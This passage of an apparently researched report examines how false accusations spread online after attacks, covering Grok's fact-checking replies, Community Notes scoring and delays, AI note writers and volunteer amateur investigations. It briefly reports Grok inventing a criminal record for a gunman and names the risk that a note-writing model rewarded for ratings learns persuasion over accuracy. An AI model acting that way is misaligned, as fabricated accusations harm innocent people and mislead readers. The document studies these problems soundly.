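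A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok may not have caused it. The Grok group included users who had only asked Grok whether a claim was true. A question is less provoking than a contradiction, so it might have drawn fewer attacks even if the user had put it to a human. Caramancion acknowledges that people who turn to Grok may also differ in tone or audience from people who argue directly.

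The sampling could also have exaggerated the gap. A correction qualified only if it had received at least one reply. For a direct correction, that usually means a person responded. For a post that tags Grok, Grok's own answer would apparently be enough, so the Grok group could include posts that no human answered. Excluding Grok's replies from the count would be an easy way to check this.

If using Grok does protect people who post corrections, it can protect accusers too. Someone who posts "@grok is this the shooter?" can spread a name or a photograph while appearing only to ask a question. Nobody seems to have compared how often people use Grok as cover for corrections and for accusations.

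### From headlines to accusations

None of this research tested how frightened or angry readers respond to accusations against a named person in the first hours after an attack. The participants were mostly paid volunteers judging political headlines, economic claims or quiz questions, and the researchers already knew the right answers. Even the fact-checking chatbot with web search had an advantage it would lack in a manhunt, because it was instructed to cite sites such as Snopes where it could, and all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites.

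The effects on belief could well be larger in a real hunt. Most people have some prior opinion about a political headline but none about a stranger, so they would be less likely to resist a chatbot's answer, whether it supported or rejected an accusation. Time pressure also makes people rely more on software when they compare faces, and it may make them rely more on a chatbot's answers too. Anger could reduce the effects by making people who want somebody to blame reject a correct answer that an accusation is false.

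Researchers could feasibly show participants a mock social media feed with posts accusing an invented suspect of a fictional attack, have a chatbot confirm, reject or hedge on the accusation, and record whether participants repost the name. They would also need to follow up later, because most of these experiments measured belief within minutes. *Althea* (2026) cites a study in which talking to a persuasive AI about news made people more accurate at the time but worse at spotting false stories unaided four weeks later. People who drop one false accusation after talking to a chatbot may therefore be no better at recognizing the next one on their own.

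## Field data on how Community Notes corrects false posts

Corrections can change minds in an experiment partly because the researchers make sure that participants see them. On X, a correction has to reach the people who see the accusation, and reach them early. In Boston, users posted corrections as separate tweets, so people could easily read that Sunil Tripathi was a bomber and never see a denial. Community Notes addresses this by putting the correction directly under the false post, wherever the post appears. But X doesn't display a note until enough volunteers have agreed on it, which takes time.

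### How a note gets onto a post

Any enrolled contributor can write a note on any post. To enrol, people need a verified phone number, six months of activity on X and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, X shows a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. A note doesn't cause X to remove the post, and an accuser who disagrees with it can ask for another review.

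A simple vote would let whichever political camp has more volunteers decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the alternative that they had developed as employees of the company, which was then called Twitter. Their software counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- μ is the general average, which reflects how readily raters approve of notes overall.
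- iᵤ is the rater's term, which reflects how generous this particular rater is.
- iₙ is the note's own term, which reflects how helpful people find the note once the software has allowed for their viewpoints.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, so nobody has to declare their politics. It picks the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the first three terms than on the viewpoint factors, so when a shared viewpoint could explain why people like a note, the software mostly attributes their ratings to that viewpoint.

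In the 2022 version, a note was classed as "helpful" if its own term was at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if the term was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. A note also needed at least five ratings. The software ran the calculation twice, and before the second run it discarded raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time. This test and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed about half of the raters.

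### A note that one camp likes and a note that both like

Suppose a post accuses a man of murder. The contributors fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The general average is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous, so each rater's own term is zero. One note reads "Typical lies from these people. It wasn't him." Another reads "Police have not named a suspect" and links to the police statement. Five people from each camp rate each note.

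| Ratings | Note's viewpoint factor | Note's own term | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 in one camp approve, all 5 in the other disapprove | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| All 10 approve | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |
| All 5 in one camp approve, nobody in the other has rated it | 0.41 | 0.08 | No |

Viewpoints alone explain the partisan note's ratings. The model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for the camp that likes it and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the other, which are the ratings people gave. Viewpoints can't explain why both camps approve of the police note, so that note's own term has to rise, and it passes 0.40.

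In the last row, the approval could come from the note's quality or its slant, and the heavier penalty makes the software attribute most of it to slant. Another thousand approving ratings from the same camp would still leave the note's own term at about 0.08. A note with 90 approvals from one camp and 10 rejections from the other would also fail, although it would have passed Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84 percent approval. If one camp approves unanimously, a note still needs approval from about four-fifths of the other to pass.

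Wojcik and colleagues deliberately chose to withhold some good notes rather than display bad ones. That is sensible in a manhunt, where a bad note might itself name an innocent man. But it also means the system should work best when no camp wants the accusation to be true. Nobody had a political reason to believe that Tripathi was a bomber, so a note clearing him would probably have won approval from both sides. A note defending the publisher of the Minneapolis newspaper would have been less likely to win it.

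In June 2026, X users falsely claimed that a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. One such post got 4.6 million views. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that people and AI note writers submitted over 50 Community Notes explaining that the claim was false. X displayed none of them, even though they received plenty of ratings.

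The published equation still describes the basic idea, and *Be Verified*, a later explanation of the system, also gives the 0.40 threshold. But X has added to the system since 2022. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes a gate that blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. These notes carry the label "Needs More Ratings", even if they already have dozens of ratings. X also began piloting a new way of combining ratings in November 2025. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, attributes the pilot to criticism that notes were too slow.

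Organised groups may also be able to take a note down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that reached "helpful" status after about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. But people determined to keep accusing somebody could try the same thing, and even a temporary success would help them while the story was still spreading.

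### What a displayed note does

The best evidence that notes reduce sharing comes from a randomised test in which Twitter showed notes to some users and hid them from others during normal use. Wojcik and colleagues report that people who could see a note were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the tweet.

Twitter also ran survey experiments with its users. In April 2022, people who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the main claim of a misleading tweet, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But Twitter was evaluating its own product, and the survey left out tweets that broke its rules or might cause harm, which would probably have included accusations of murder against private people.

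Notes had no significant effect when the survey asked whether the tweet was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues speculate that people may accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. This is a familiar problem in politically charged manhunts, where someone can concede that a man is not the killer but keep sharing the post because they think it is right about people like him.

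Studies that didn't randomise who saw notes have produced conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two analyses by Chuai and colleagues. One found that displaying notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, and the other found that notes had no effect on engagement. These findings could both be right. The second analysis, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), compared the total likes and retweets of misleading tweets before and after Twitter expanded the feature. Those totals include likes and retweets from before a note appeared. If most people see a tweet in its first few hours, a note could strongly affect everyone who reads it and still barely change the total. The researchers suggest that the delay before notes appear may explain why they found no reduction.

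The 2025 review cites evidence that notes also make users more likely to delete a post, and quicker to do so. For somebody falsely accused of murder, deletion is better than a correction under his photograph. But the review also cites a study in which users gained followers and engagement after receiving a note, so some accusers may still benefit.

The review also describes an experiment by Kankham and Hou, who compared notes with links to related news articles. Both reduced belief in false rumours, but notes worked better on positive rumours and links on negative ones. An accusation is a negative rumour, so a link to a news report might help an innocent suspect more than a volunteer's note would. This is only one experiment, though, and a note can contain such a link.

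### How long people wait for a note

Estimates of the delay in Community Notes range from minutes to weeks, mostly because they measure different things. *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study by ISD, a research group that tracks online extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. The research institute DDIA found that notes took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022, according to Fortune (2025).

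An average of 14 days is compatible with a median of 15 hours. If nine notes in ten took 15 hours and the tenth took four and a half months, the average would be about 14 days. The median better describes a typical note. DDIA's more important finding is that over 90 percent of notes never go live.

R Street Institute (2026) gives a median of 6.3 hours for notes written by people to reach a verdict. This is much shorter than ISD's figure, but it apparently measures the time from when someone writes the note, not from when someone publishes the false post. Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’* reports the company's claim that, after it rebuilt the scoring system, notes can appear less than 20 minutes after a post. This is a best case, and the medians suggest that few notes come close to it.

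The usual delay before a note appears may not predict the delay during a manhunt. A sensational story attracts more volunteers, which should speed up the ratings. But ISD found that during natural disasters and political violence, false posts multiply faster than volunteers can deal with them.

### Notes on posts that people put to Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, compared corrections from Grok and Community Notes on the same posts. They collected a random sample of Grok's replies on X from 7 March 2025, when users could first call it into threads, to 28 May. After removing incomplete exchanges, they had 169,137 pairs of questions and replies about 69,157 distinct posts, which they looked up in X's public database of notes.

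Contributors or other users requested a note for 11.2 percent of these posts, but only 3,381 posts, or 4.9 percent, received at least one. Those posts had 8,018 notes in total, because contributors often write several on the same post. Raters found 18.8 percent of the notes, about 1,500, helpful.

Many of the posts needed no correction, so the 4.9 percent figure does not measure failure. People also asked Grok about football, films and jokes. A language model sorted the questions by purpose and classified 17.8 percent as checking whether something was true. Posts that attracted such questions received notes more often than the rest, but the absolute difference was small. About 10 percent received a note and 2.2 percent received a helpful one. Posts about crime were also among the most likely to get a note, at 6.9 percent. Some of the posts without notes will have been true, and it is unclear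 how many were false.

Requests for information were the largest category of questions, at 36.6 percent. One of the researchers' examples is "Who is in this picture?" Someone who asks that during a manhunt wants a name rather than a correction, so some of Grok's factual work does not count as checking.

Grok itself was very fast, with a median response time of 2.68 minutes. But users took hours to ask:

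| Event | Median time after the post |
|---|---|
| A user asks Grok to verify it | 6.0 hours |
| Someone first requests a note | 7.5 hours |
| Someone first writes a note | 10 hours |
| A helpful note first appears | 21 hours |

These medians come from different sets of posts, since only a small minority reached the last stage, so the gaps between them are approximate. They still suggest that ratings are only part of the delay. The median time before anyone wrote a note was 10 hours. Adding R Street's 6.3 hours for a verdict gives about 16 hours, close to ISD's median. Even if ratings were instant, a typical note would still be several hours behind Grok.

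For 85.7 percent of posts that eventually got a helpful note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared. Grok's answer is therefore often the only potential correction in the thread for several hours, but Bobek and colleagues didn't assess whether the answers were right. Grok also has no note to cite during this period. Its answers about the Tel Aviv airport video improved once a note existed.

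Asking Grok about a post doesn't seem to draw Community Notes volunteers to it. The number of times users had called on Grok had no significant association with requests for notes or with helpful notes, after the researchers controlled for the post's popularity, subject and other features. Ten people could ask Grok whether an accusation was true without any contributor noticing that the post needed a note. Bobek and colleagues suggest that X could use these questions to direct contributors' attention.

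Posts with pictures or video had about twice the odds of getting a helpful note, which is encouraging for manhunts because accusations often come with a photograph. But posts from accounts with more followers had lower odds, other things being equal. This could mean that the most influential accusers are corrected least, though the researchers did not test why the odds were lower.

Bobek and colleagues also had to leave out exchanges if either the question or Grok's reply was no longer available. People who accuse an innocent man have good reason to delete what they wrote, as some of the amateurs in Boston did, so the worst exchanges may be missing. The study covers only Grok's first three months in public threads, when many users were just trying it out. More than three-quarters of users asked it only one question.

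### Early corrections with small audiences, late ones with large audiences

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly people lose interest in a post. Suppose that the number of views still to come halves every 6 hours. The share remaining after t hours is then

remaining share = (1/2)^(t/6)

A correction at 6 hours comes before half of all views. The remaining views halve every 6 hours, so a correction at 21 hours comes before only about 9 percent of the total. The last column below assumes that a note makes each person who sees it 30 percent less likely to repost, about the middle of the range from Twitter's randomised test.

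| Correction appears after | Views still to come | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 96% | 29% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 15% |
| 15 hours | 18% | 5% |
| 21 hours | 9% | 3% |

A 3 percent reduction would be very hard to detect in a comparison of total retweets, which is roughly what Chuai and colleagues attempted. The table doesn't count the later views that a note prevents by reducing reposts. Its results also depend heavily on how quickly views are assumed to taper off. If the number of views still to come halved every 3 hours, a note at 21 hours would precede less than 1 percent of a post's total views. If it halved every 12 hours, the note would precede about 30 percent.

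Some accusations end before a typical note would appear. Twitter users presented Tripathi as a suspect named by the police for a little over four hours before the FBI named the Tsarnaevs. A typical note would have appeared the following night. It might have been more useful against the rumour about the Saudi man, which came back after the official announcement and kept circulating.

Grok usually responds much sooner than a note appears, but few people see most of its replies. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Most of these replies were deep in a thread, where few people other than the user who asked would see them, while a note rated helpful appears under the original post.

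If a false accusation gets a million views, a note added after 21 hours would be visible for about 88,000 of them, which is 2,000 times the audience of a median Grok reply. That comparison favors the note too much, because most posts never get one. If the chance of a helpful note were only 2.2 percent, as it was for posts that people asked Grok to verify, the expected number of views with a note would be about 2,000, or 45 times the reply's audience. Both the expected views with a note and the reply's audience would probably be higher in practice, because popular posts are more likely to attract notes and replies under them get more readers. The note still has a clear advantage in reach, even though it is late and unlikely.

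The small audience for Grok's replies limits their harm as well as their benefit. If Grok wrongly confirms to 44 people that a man is a killer, it adds little to the effect of a post that a million people have already seen. Even a hundred such replies would get about 4,400 impressions in total. On these figures, the accusing posts should usually matter much more than Grok's answers to them. This fits what reporters found in the case of Michael Mallinson, the retired banker falsely accused of killing Charlie Kirk.

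Replies with few readers can still do harm, because the person who asks may be deciding whether to repost the accusation to thousands of followers, and one answer can determine that choice. Small audiences also add up. Half of the replies in the sample had at least 44 impressions each, so together they had at least 3.7 million, and the sample was only part of what Grok wrote in those months. However, any one accused person is affected only by the replies about him.

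### What screenshots change

The median of 44 impressions is a poor guide to how many people see the rare Grok reply that spreads beyond its thread. When somebody posts a screenshot of a reply, the audience depends on that person's followers, and the views count towards the new post, not the original reply. A post resharing Grok's invented criminal record for the Idaho gunman had 1.8 million views, about 40,000 times the audience of the median reply.

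Accusers can choose to share only the replies that suit them, so the answers that reach a large audience may be much worse than the average answer. But people can just as easily post a screenshot of Grok clearing someone, and nobody seems to have counted which kind of reply people share more often.

Corrections don't easily reach copies of a false post. A screenshot doesn't show a Community Note or a Grok correction that came later. CBS News found that after the Kirk shooting, Grok issued its correction when the wrong name had already spread.

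Screenshots had the same effect before people used Grok this way. In July 2024, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions* traces how users on X spread a screenshot of a LinkedIn post about the attack after the original was deleted. Five hours after the attack, a false name for the suspect appeared on X with that screenshot as supposed evidence.

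### Notes on false names after Southport, Kirk and Bondi

X publishes its notes and ratings, so it should be fairly easy to count the notes on wrong-person identifications and how many were shown to readers. Nobody appears to have done this for any of these three attacks. The partial data suggest that volunteers respond to false names, but readers often don't see their notes.

After the Southport attack, the false name "Ali al-Shakati" supported a story that the killer was a Muslim migrant. The police said the next day that a name circulating online was incorrect. Full Fact's *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* cites a post by the activist Laurence Fox that amplified the story and had over 850,000 views in the first 48 hours. If the post's views had declined as in the timing example, fewer than one in ten of them would have come after a note added at 21 hours.

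The think tank Demos later analysed notes that contributors had proposed for posts about the attack and the subsequent riots. According to The New World's *The Southport riots and Twitter's failure*, notes appeared on fewer than 5 percent of the posts in the dataset. Because at least one volunteer had tried to correct each of these posts, that figure is worse than the 4.9 percent of posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample that had any note, displayed or not. The Demos figure covers all kinds of claims about Southport, so the rate for the false name alone could have been higher or lower. Some of the proposed notes may also have been wrong or unnecessary.

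The only example from the Kirk shooting is a note in the Birdwatch Archive (2025) from late afternoon on 12 September, Utah time. It states that Tyler Robinson had been named as the suspect and was in custody, and it links to Fox News and CNN. The archive's entry doesn't include the post, which may have accused somebody else or claimed that the gunman was still free. It also doesn't record whether the note was displayed.

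Even if that note did correct a wrong name, nobody could have written it until the authorities announced the arrest, two days after strangers began accusing Mallinson. On the first day, a contributor could have written that the police had named no one. But such a note gives raters less evidence to judge by than one that names the culprit, and some may prefer to wait.

The best data come from the Bondi Beach attack, although they concern the rescuer and not a suspect. Indicator found 358 notes, written between 14 and 16 December 2025, about whether the man who disarmed a gunman was Ahmed al-Ahmed or the fictitious Edward Crabtree. On the day of the attack, more than 11 percent of all notes on X were about the rescuer's identity. The search terms included both names, so the 358 may include notes that promoted the hoax as well as notes that corrected it.

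That is a lot of volunteer work on one false name, which suggests that a shortage of people willing to write corrections was not the main obstacle. If these notes did no better than the average DDIA found, fewer than 36 of them were displayed. There is no similar count for Naveed Akram, the Sydney man whom users mistook for a gunman with the same name. A note for him would have had to explain that the two men shared a name, which contributors could hardly have known until he said so.

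## Field data on AI-written notes and displaced volunteers

Volunteers usually take hours to write a Community Note, which then has to wait for ratings. Since September 2025, X has tried to get notes written sooner by letting AI note writers propose them, though people still rate every note. Faster notes could put a correction under a false accusation before most readers see the post, but if AI writers drive volunteers away, nobody may be left to handle the cases that software can't.

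### Why let software write notes?

Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, set out the reasoning for AI-written notes in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a few months before the first AI writer started. They argue that readers trust a note because people who usually disagree have approved it, whoever drafted it, so software can do much of the searching and drafting as long as only people rate the notes. Software could also cover obscure claims that volunteers would miss. Developers could train a model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and reward it for drafts that all of them would approve.

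Li and colleagues name four risks:

1. A model that aims for good ratings may learn to be persuasive rather than accurate. In a manhunt, it might clear one innocent man with a polished note that names another.
2. Volunteers may lose interest in writing once software does most of it, and some raters may leave with them.
3. Notes may all come to sound alike. This would matter little to somebody falsely accused of murder.
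4. Software may produce more notes than people can rate.

They also think people are good at handling breaking news, where information is scarce and changes quickly. If so, losing volunteers would do the most damage in the first hours of a manhunt.

One of their proposals is to save raters' time by reusing an approved note on similar posts. That could help a lot when hundreds of posts repeat one accusation, but the matching would have to be very accurate. After the Bondi Beach attack, a correct note about the gunman Naveed Akram would have been disastrous if it had been attached to a photograph of the innocent man with the same name.

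### How an AI note gets onto a post

The fullest description of the system comes from X's own Community Notes team, which has an interest in its success. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, explain that a new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass an abuse check. Another program estimates whether raters would find the notes helpful, but none of these checks establishes whether a note is true.

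AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have doubted. The shortest list gets about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several people. The longest, which only writers with a good record can see, gets about 24,000. A single indirect sign of doubt is enough to put a post on it, such as someone asking Grok whether the post is true. X now uses these questions to direct AI writers, as Bobek and colleagues had suggested doing for human contributors.

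Half the posts are at least ten hours old when they reach the shortest list, compared with about three hours for the longest list. Suppose an AI writer drafts a note at three hours and raters take another six, so the note appears at nine hours. If the number of remaining views halves every six hours, as in the earlier example, the note would appear before about 35 percent of all views and cut reposts by about 11 percent. A note at 21 hours would cut reposts by 3 percent.

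X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses two Grok models that search the web and X before drafting a note. Other models then check the draft for reasons to reject it. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and if the note describes a picture as out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture. This is a sensible safeguard for manhunts, where users often put false captions on real photographs.

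The Community Writer is very selective. In four weeks of June 2026, the longest list contained 682,889 posts. Software discarded 83 percent as unlikely to get a displayed note. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of the rest and submitted notes on 8,981. Its notes were displayed on 946 posts.

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its score, which is the number of its notes displayed minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A score of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. A note that many people rate but disagree about counts as a failure, which discourages AI writers from making accusations that one political camp wants to believe. Even so, the R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8 percent of AI-written political notes, compared with 5.7 percent of those written by people. But the AI figure covers only posts that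 the AI writers selected.

### A three-month trial on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. For each post, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and checked who had written the post and how readers responded to it. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one of under 280 characters with at least one link. GPT-5-mini could process pictures directly but received only a preview image of each video, so it relied on Grok for the content of the footage. Software checked the link, length and likely helpfulness before submitting the note.

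The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts and none on the other 783. In total, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

| | AI writer's notes | People's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of left-leaning raters who found a note helpful | 80% | 68% |
| Average share of neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| Average share of right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |
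| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated unhelpful overall | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median time to display | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes, yet X displayed fewer of them, in large part because they came later. At the time, X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then people had often written their own notes. Later notes get fewer ratings, and X's software gives a note with few ratings a low score even if those ratings are good. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 28 percent of the AI notes and 27 percent of the human ones.

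The AI writer's advantage was real but small. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, they rated them equally 71 percent of the time, the AI note higher 15.8 percent of the time, and the human note higher 13.2 percent of the time. When both kinds were written within an hour of each other, the AI notes that X displayed took a median of 4.6 hours to appear and the human ones 5.6. That comparison included only 90 displayed notes, so the difference could easily be chance.

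The R Street Institute's results look better for AI than Li and Bakker's. Over the seven months to March 2026, X displayed 18.0 percent of all AI notes and 8.9 percent of all human ones. The two studies probably differ because Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, whereas the R Street Institute counted every note people wrote, including many warnings about cryptocurrency spam. Li and Bakker's comparison is therefore the better guide to whether AI or people write better notes.

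Neither study independently checked whether the notes were accurate. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters who found fault with a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a person had written it. They were more likely to say a note wasn't needed if an AI had written it, for example because it took a joke literally.

Li and Bakker don't report whether any notes concerned the identity of a suspect. Their list of topics puts crime under social issues and terrorism under international conflicts, so readers can't separate out the results for either. The trial period included the Bondi Beach attack and the shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti. X publishes all notes, so researchers could look for any that Li and Bakker's AI writer wrote about people whom users falsely accused in those cases.

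Some of the results bear on manhunts indirectly. The AI writer had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and it couldn't run a reverse image search or check for an invisible watermark. It would therefore have had trouble with a face that AI had "unmasked". Its instructions were also to write a note only if the evidence clearly showed that the main claim was false or misleading. In the first hour after an attack, there may be no evidence either way about a man strangers have accused, so the AI writer would probably have written nothing.

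The Community Writer did not write notes on 6.9 percent of posts for lack of evidence. People wrote notes on 45 percent of those posts, and X displayed a human note on 12 percent. Volunteers may have found evidence that the software missed, or evidence may have appeared later. The Community Writer tries again on some recent posts after 45 minutes, but in June these second attempts led to displayed notes on just 58 posts.

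### How much AI now writes

AI's share of displayed notes has risen very quickly. As recently as November 2025, Mantzarlis wrote in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that AI was not replacing people "yet".

| Period | AI share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early count | 5 to 10% a day, from eight accounts | Columbia Journalism Review |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
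| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | 52% from the Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

X also loosened its rules during this period. In Li and Bakker's trial, AI writers could work only on English posts that enough users had flagged. By June 2026, a single question to Grok could send a post to an established writer, and the Community Writer had instructions to answer in the post's language.

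Indicator wrote in May that power over notes was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues' later figures suggest that much of it has passed to X, since X's Community Writer runs through several accounts. It must meet the same requirements as other AI writers, and people still rate its notes. But Grok also cites displayed notes when it answers questions, as it did with the fake video of the Tel Aviv airport. A reader could now see a note that Grok wrote and a Grok reply that agrees with it, and count them as two opinions, although the main independent check on both is the people who rate notes.

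Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar note systems. Miller and colleagues list all three but don't mention AI writers on any of them.

### Did Grok drive volunteers away?

AI could displace volunteers if people ask Grok instead of writing a note, or if they stop writing because AI note writers submit notes first.

The evidence that Grok displaced volunteers is mostly about timing. Glauser reports that Renault and colleagues saw new notes fall substantially around March 2025, when X users could first call Grok into threads. This would make sense if users see Grok as a substitute, since writing a note takes research and X usually doesn't display it, while Grok replies within minutes.

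But other things could have reduced note writing that spring. A US presidential election and a change of government may have temporarily raised the number of notes in the preceding months. Contributors may have given up because so few of their notes appeared. X may also have changed its software or notifications, or lost users for unrelated reasons.

Zhou and Hou project the trend from the months before Grok arrived and compare it with the number of notes volunteers actually wrote. This is better than comparing two months, but it assumes the earlier trend would have continued without Grok. Suppose volunteers wrote 60,000, 66,000 and 72,000 notes in the three months before Grok arrived, and 60,000 in the month after. A straight line predicts 78,000, so Grok seems to have reduced the total by 18,000 notes, or 23 percent. But if an election caused the rise and 60,000 is the normal level, Grok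 caused no reduction.

A more convincing test would check whether the languages and subjects in which people use Grok most also lost the most notes, as we would expect if Grok displaced them. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4 percent overall in 2025, while the number writing in Japanese grew by 8 percent. Without knowing how much Japanese users rely on Grok, we can't tell whether this difference counts against displacement.

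Data on individual posts give some reason to doubt that Grok displaced volunteer note writers. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users called Grok to a post and whether the post got a helpful note. Wack and Warren looked at 968 posts that people had asked Grok to check and that eventually displayed a note. Only 55 displayed the note before the first question, so people who asked Grok were rarely ignoring a correction already displayed. Neither finding rules out that some volunteers got used to asking Grok and stopped writing notes altogether.

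### Did AI writers replace human ones?

The R Street Institute found no sign that AI writers were displacing people. Human contributors wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026. These figures don't cover Grok's effect the previous spring, and they are already out of date because AI writers' share of notes has since grown. AI writers produced 12.7 percent of notes in March, but the Community Writer alone produced 41 percent in June.

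Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42 percent had no note by a person. They infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need for another. But displacement would produce the same result, because a volunteer who would have written the note finds that one already exists. Readers gain if she moves on to a post that nobody has corrected, but they may eventually lose if this happens every day and she quits.

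The reported growth in displayed notes suggests some displacement. The number displayed each day rose by 86 percent between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. Suppose X displayed 100 notes a day at the start, practically all written by people, and 186 at the end. If the Community Writer still produced 52 percent, it wrote about 97 of the 186, leaving at most 89 written by people. Displayed human notes would then have fallen by at least 11 percent.

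This estimate is rough because it combines a share from June with a total from September. People may also have written as many notes as before but lost the competition for ratings. Even so, on these figures X displays far more corrections than before, and the loss of human notes is small compared with the gain. There could still be a loss in breaking news that the average doesn't show, since Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well there. Nobody has published separate figures for accusations after an attack.

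### Raters and sources

Faster drafting helps an accused person only if enough people rate the note. X generally won't display a note until it has at least ten ratings, and in June, 54 percent of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten. AI notes use raters' time more efficiently. The R Street Institute calculates that people gave 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human one. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

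The effect of losing volunteers depends on which raters leave as well as how many. If raters left evenly from both political camps, AI's efficiency could make up for a large loss. If most of one camp left, X could display very few notes on a politically charged accusation, however good the drafts were, because approval from the other camp alone counts for little. Early deletion of notes could make this worse if the first few raters want the accusation to be true.

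Notes without reputable sources are less likely to be rated helpful, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of note writing across languages. Every AI note in the R Street Institute's data had a link, often to news agencies and fact-checkers. AI writers can find a denial within seconds of its publication, but someone has to obtain and publish it first. The New York police took down Camden Lee's photograph without publicly clearing him, so an AI writer would have had no statement to cite.

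## Observed cases of organised amateur investigation

Community Notes can correct a false accusation only after somebody has published it. Some amateur groups try to keep the names of wrongly accused people from becoming public by agreeing on how members share material and whom they tell. If these groups do well with the same software that other crowds use badly, a crowd's organisation may matter more than its tools.

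### The Sedition Hunters

More than 2,000 people attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and hundreds of them streamed or posted video of it. The FBI asked the public to help identify them, and a community formed on Twitter around the hashtag #SeditionHunters. Yu and colleagues collected 321,662 English tweets with that hashtag, involving 65,282 users, from the year starting with its first use on 12 January 2021. They sorted the tweets into topics with software and mapped who retweeted whom.

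Only about 8 percent of the tweets contained anything new. A few accounts produced the material, and thousands of others passed it on. Of the 63,859 accounts in the retweet network, 63 percent were linked to just one other account, and fewer than 2 percent to more than ten. Nearly half had retweeted the main account, @SeditionHunters, which never retweeted anyone.

The leading accounts filtered what others found and combined pictures of each suspect into "Do You Know" posters. Members gave unidentified people nicknames based on their appearance, such as "lord long hair", so they could discuss them for months without knowing their names. They tracked progress in shared spreadsheets and on websites. Many posters carried instructions to contact the FBI and not to post names on social media.

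The rule about names was only a request, though, and Yu and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring or preventing breaches. They warn that disinformation could spread easily in a community so dependent on a few accounts. They also imply that the community has made mistakes, but write that it seems willing to learn from them.

The community also had some face-matching software. One website let users submit a portrait and get back similar faces. Its creator kept it from linking faces to named people because he or she thought this could cause serious misidentification. The tool could still help users gather material. Yu and colleagues don't report how often people used it or how accurate it was. Members could also have used commercial face-search services without mentioning it in their tweets.

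Yu and colleagues credit the community with contributing to numerous arrests and court cases, but they studied tweets and did not check whether the names sent to the FBI were right. They also don't estimate how many of the more than 840 arrests from the official investigation by June 2022 began with an amateur. The Sedition Hunters had an enormous amount of footage and no deadline, while the Boston crowd had a single night. Whatever its rules, a group that can wait a month for a better picture has less reason to guess.

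### The retired firefighter

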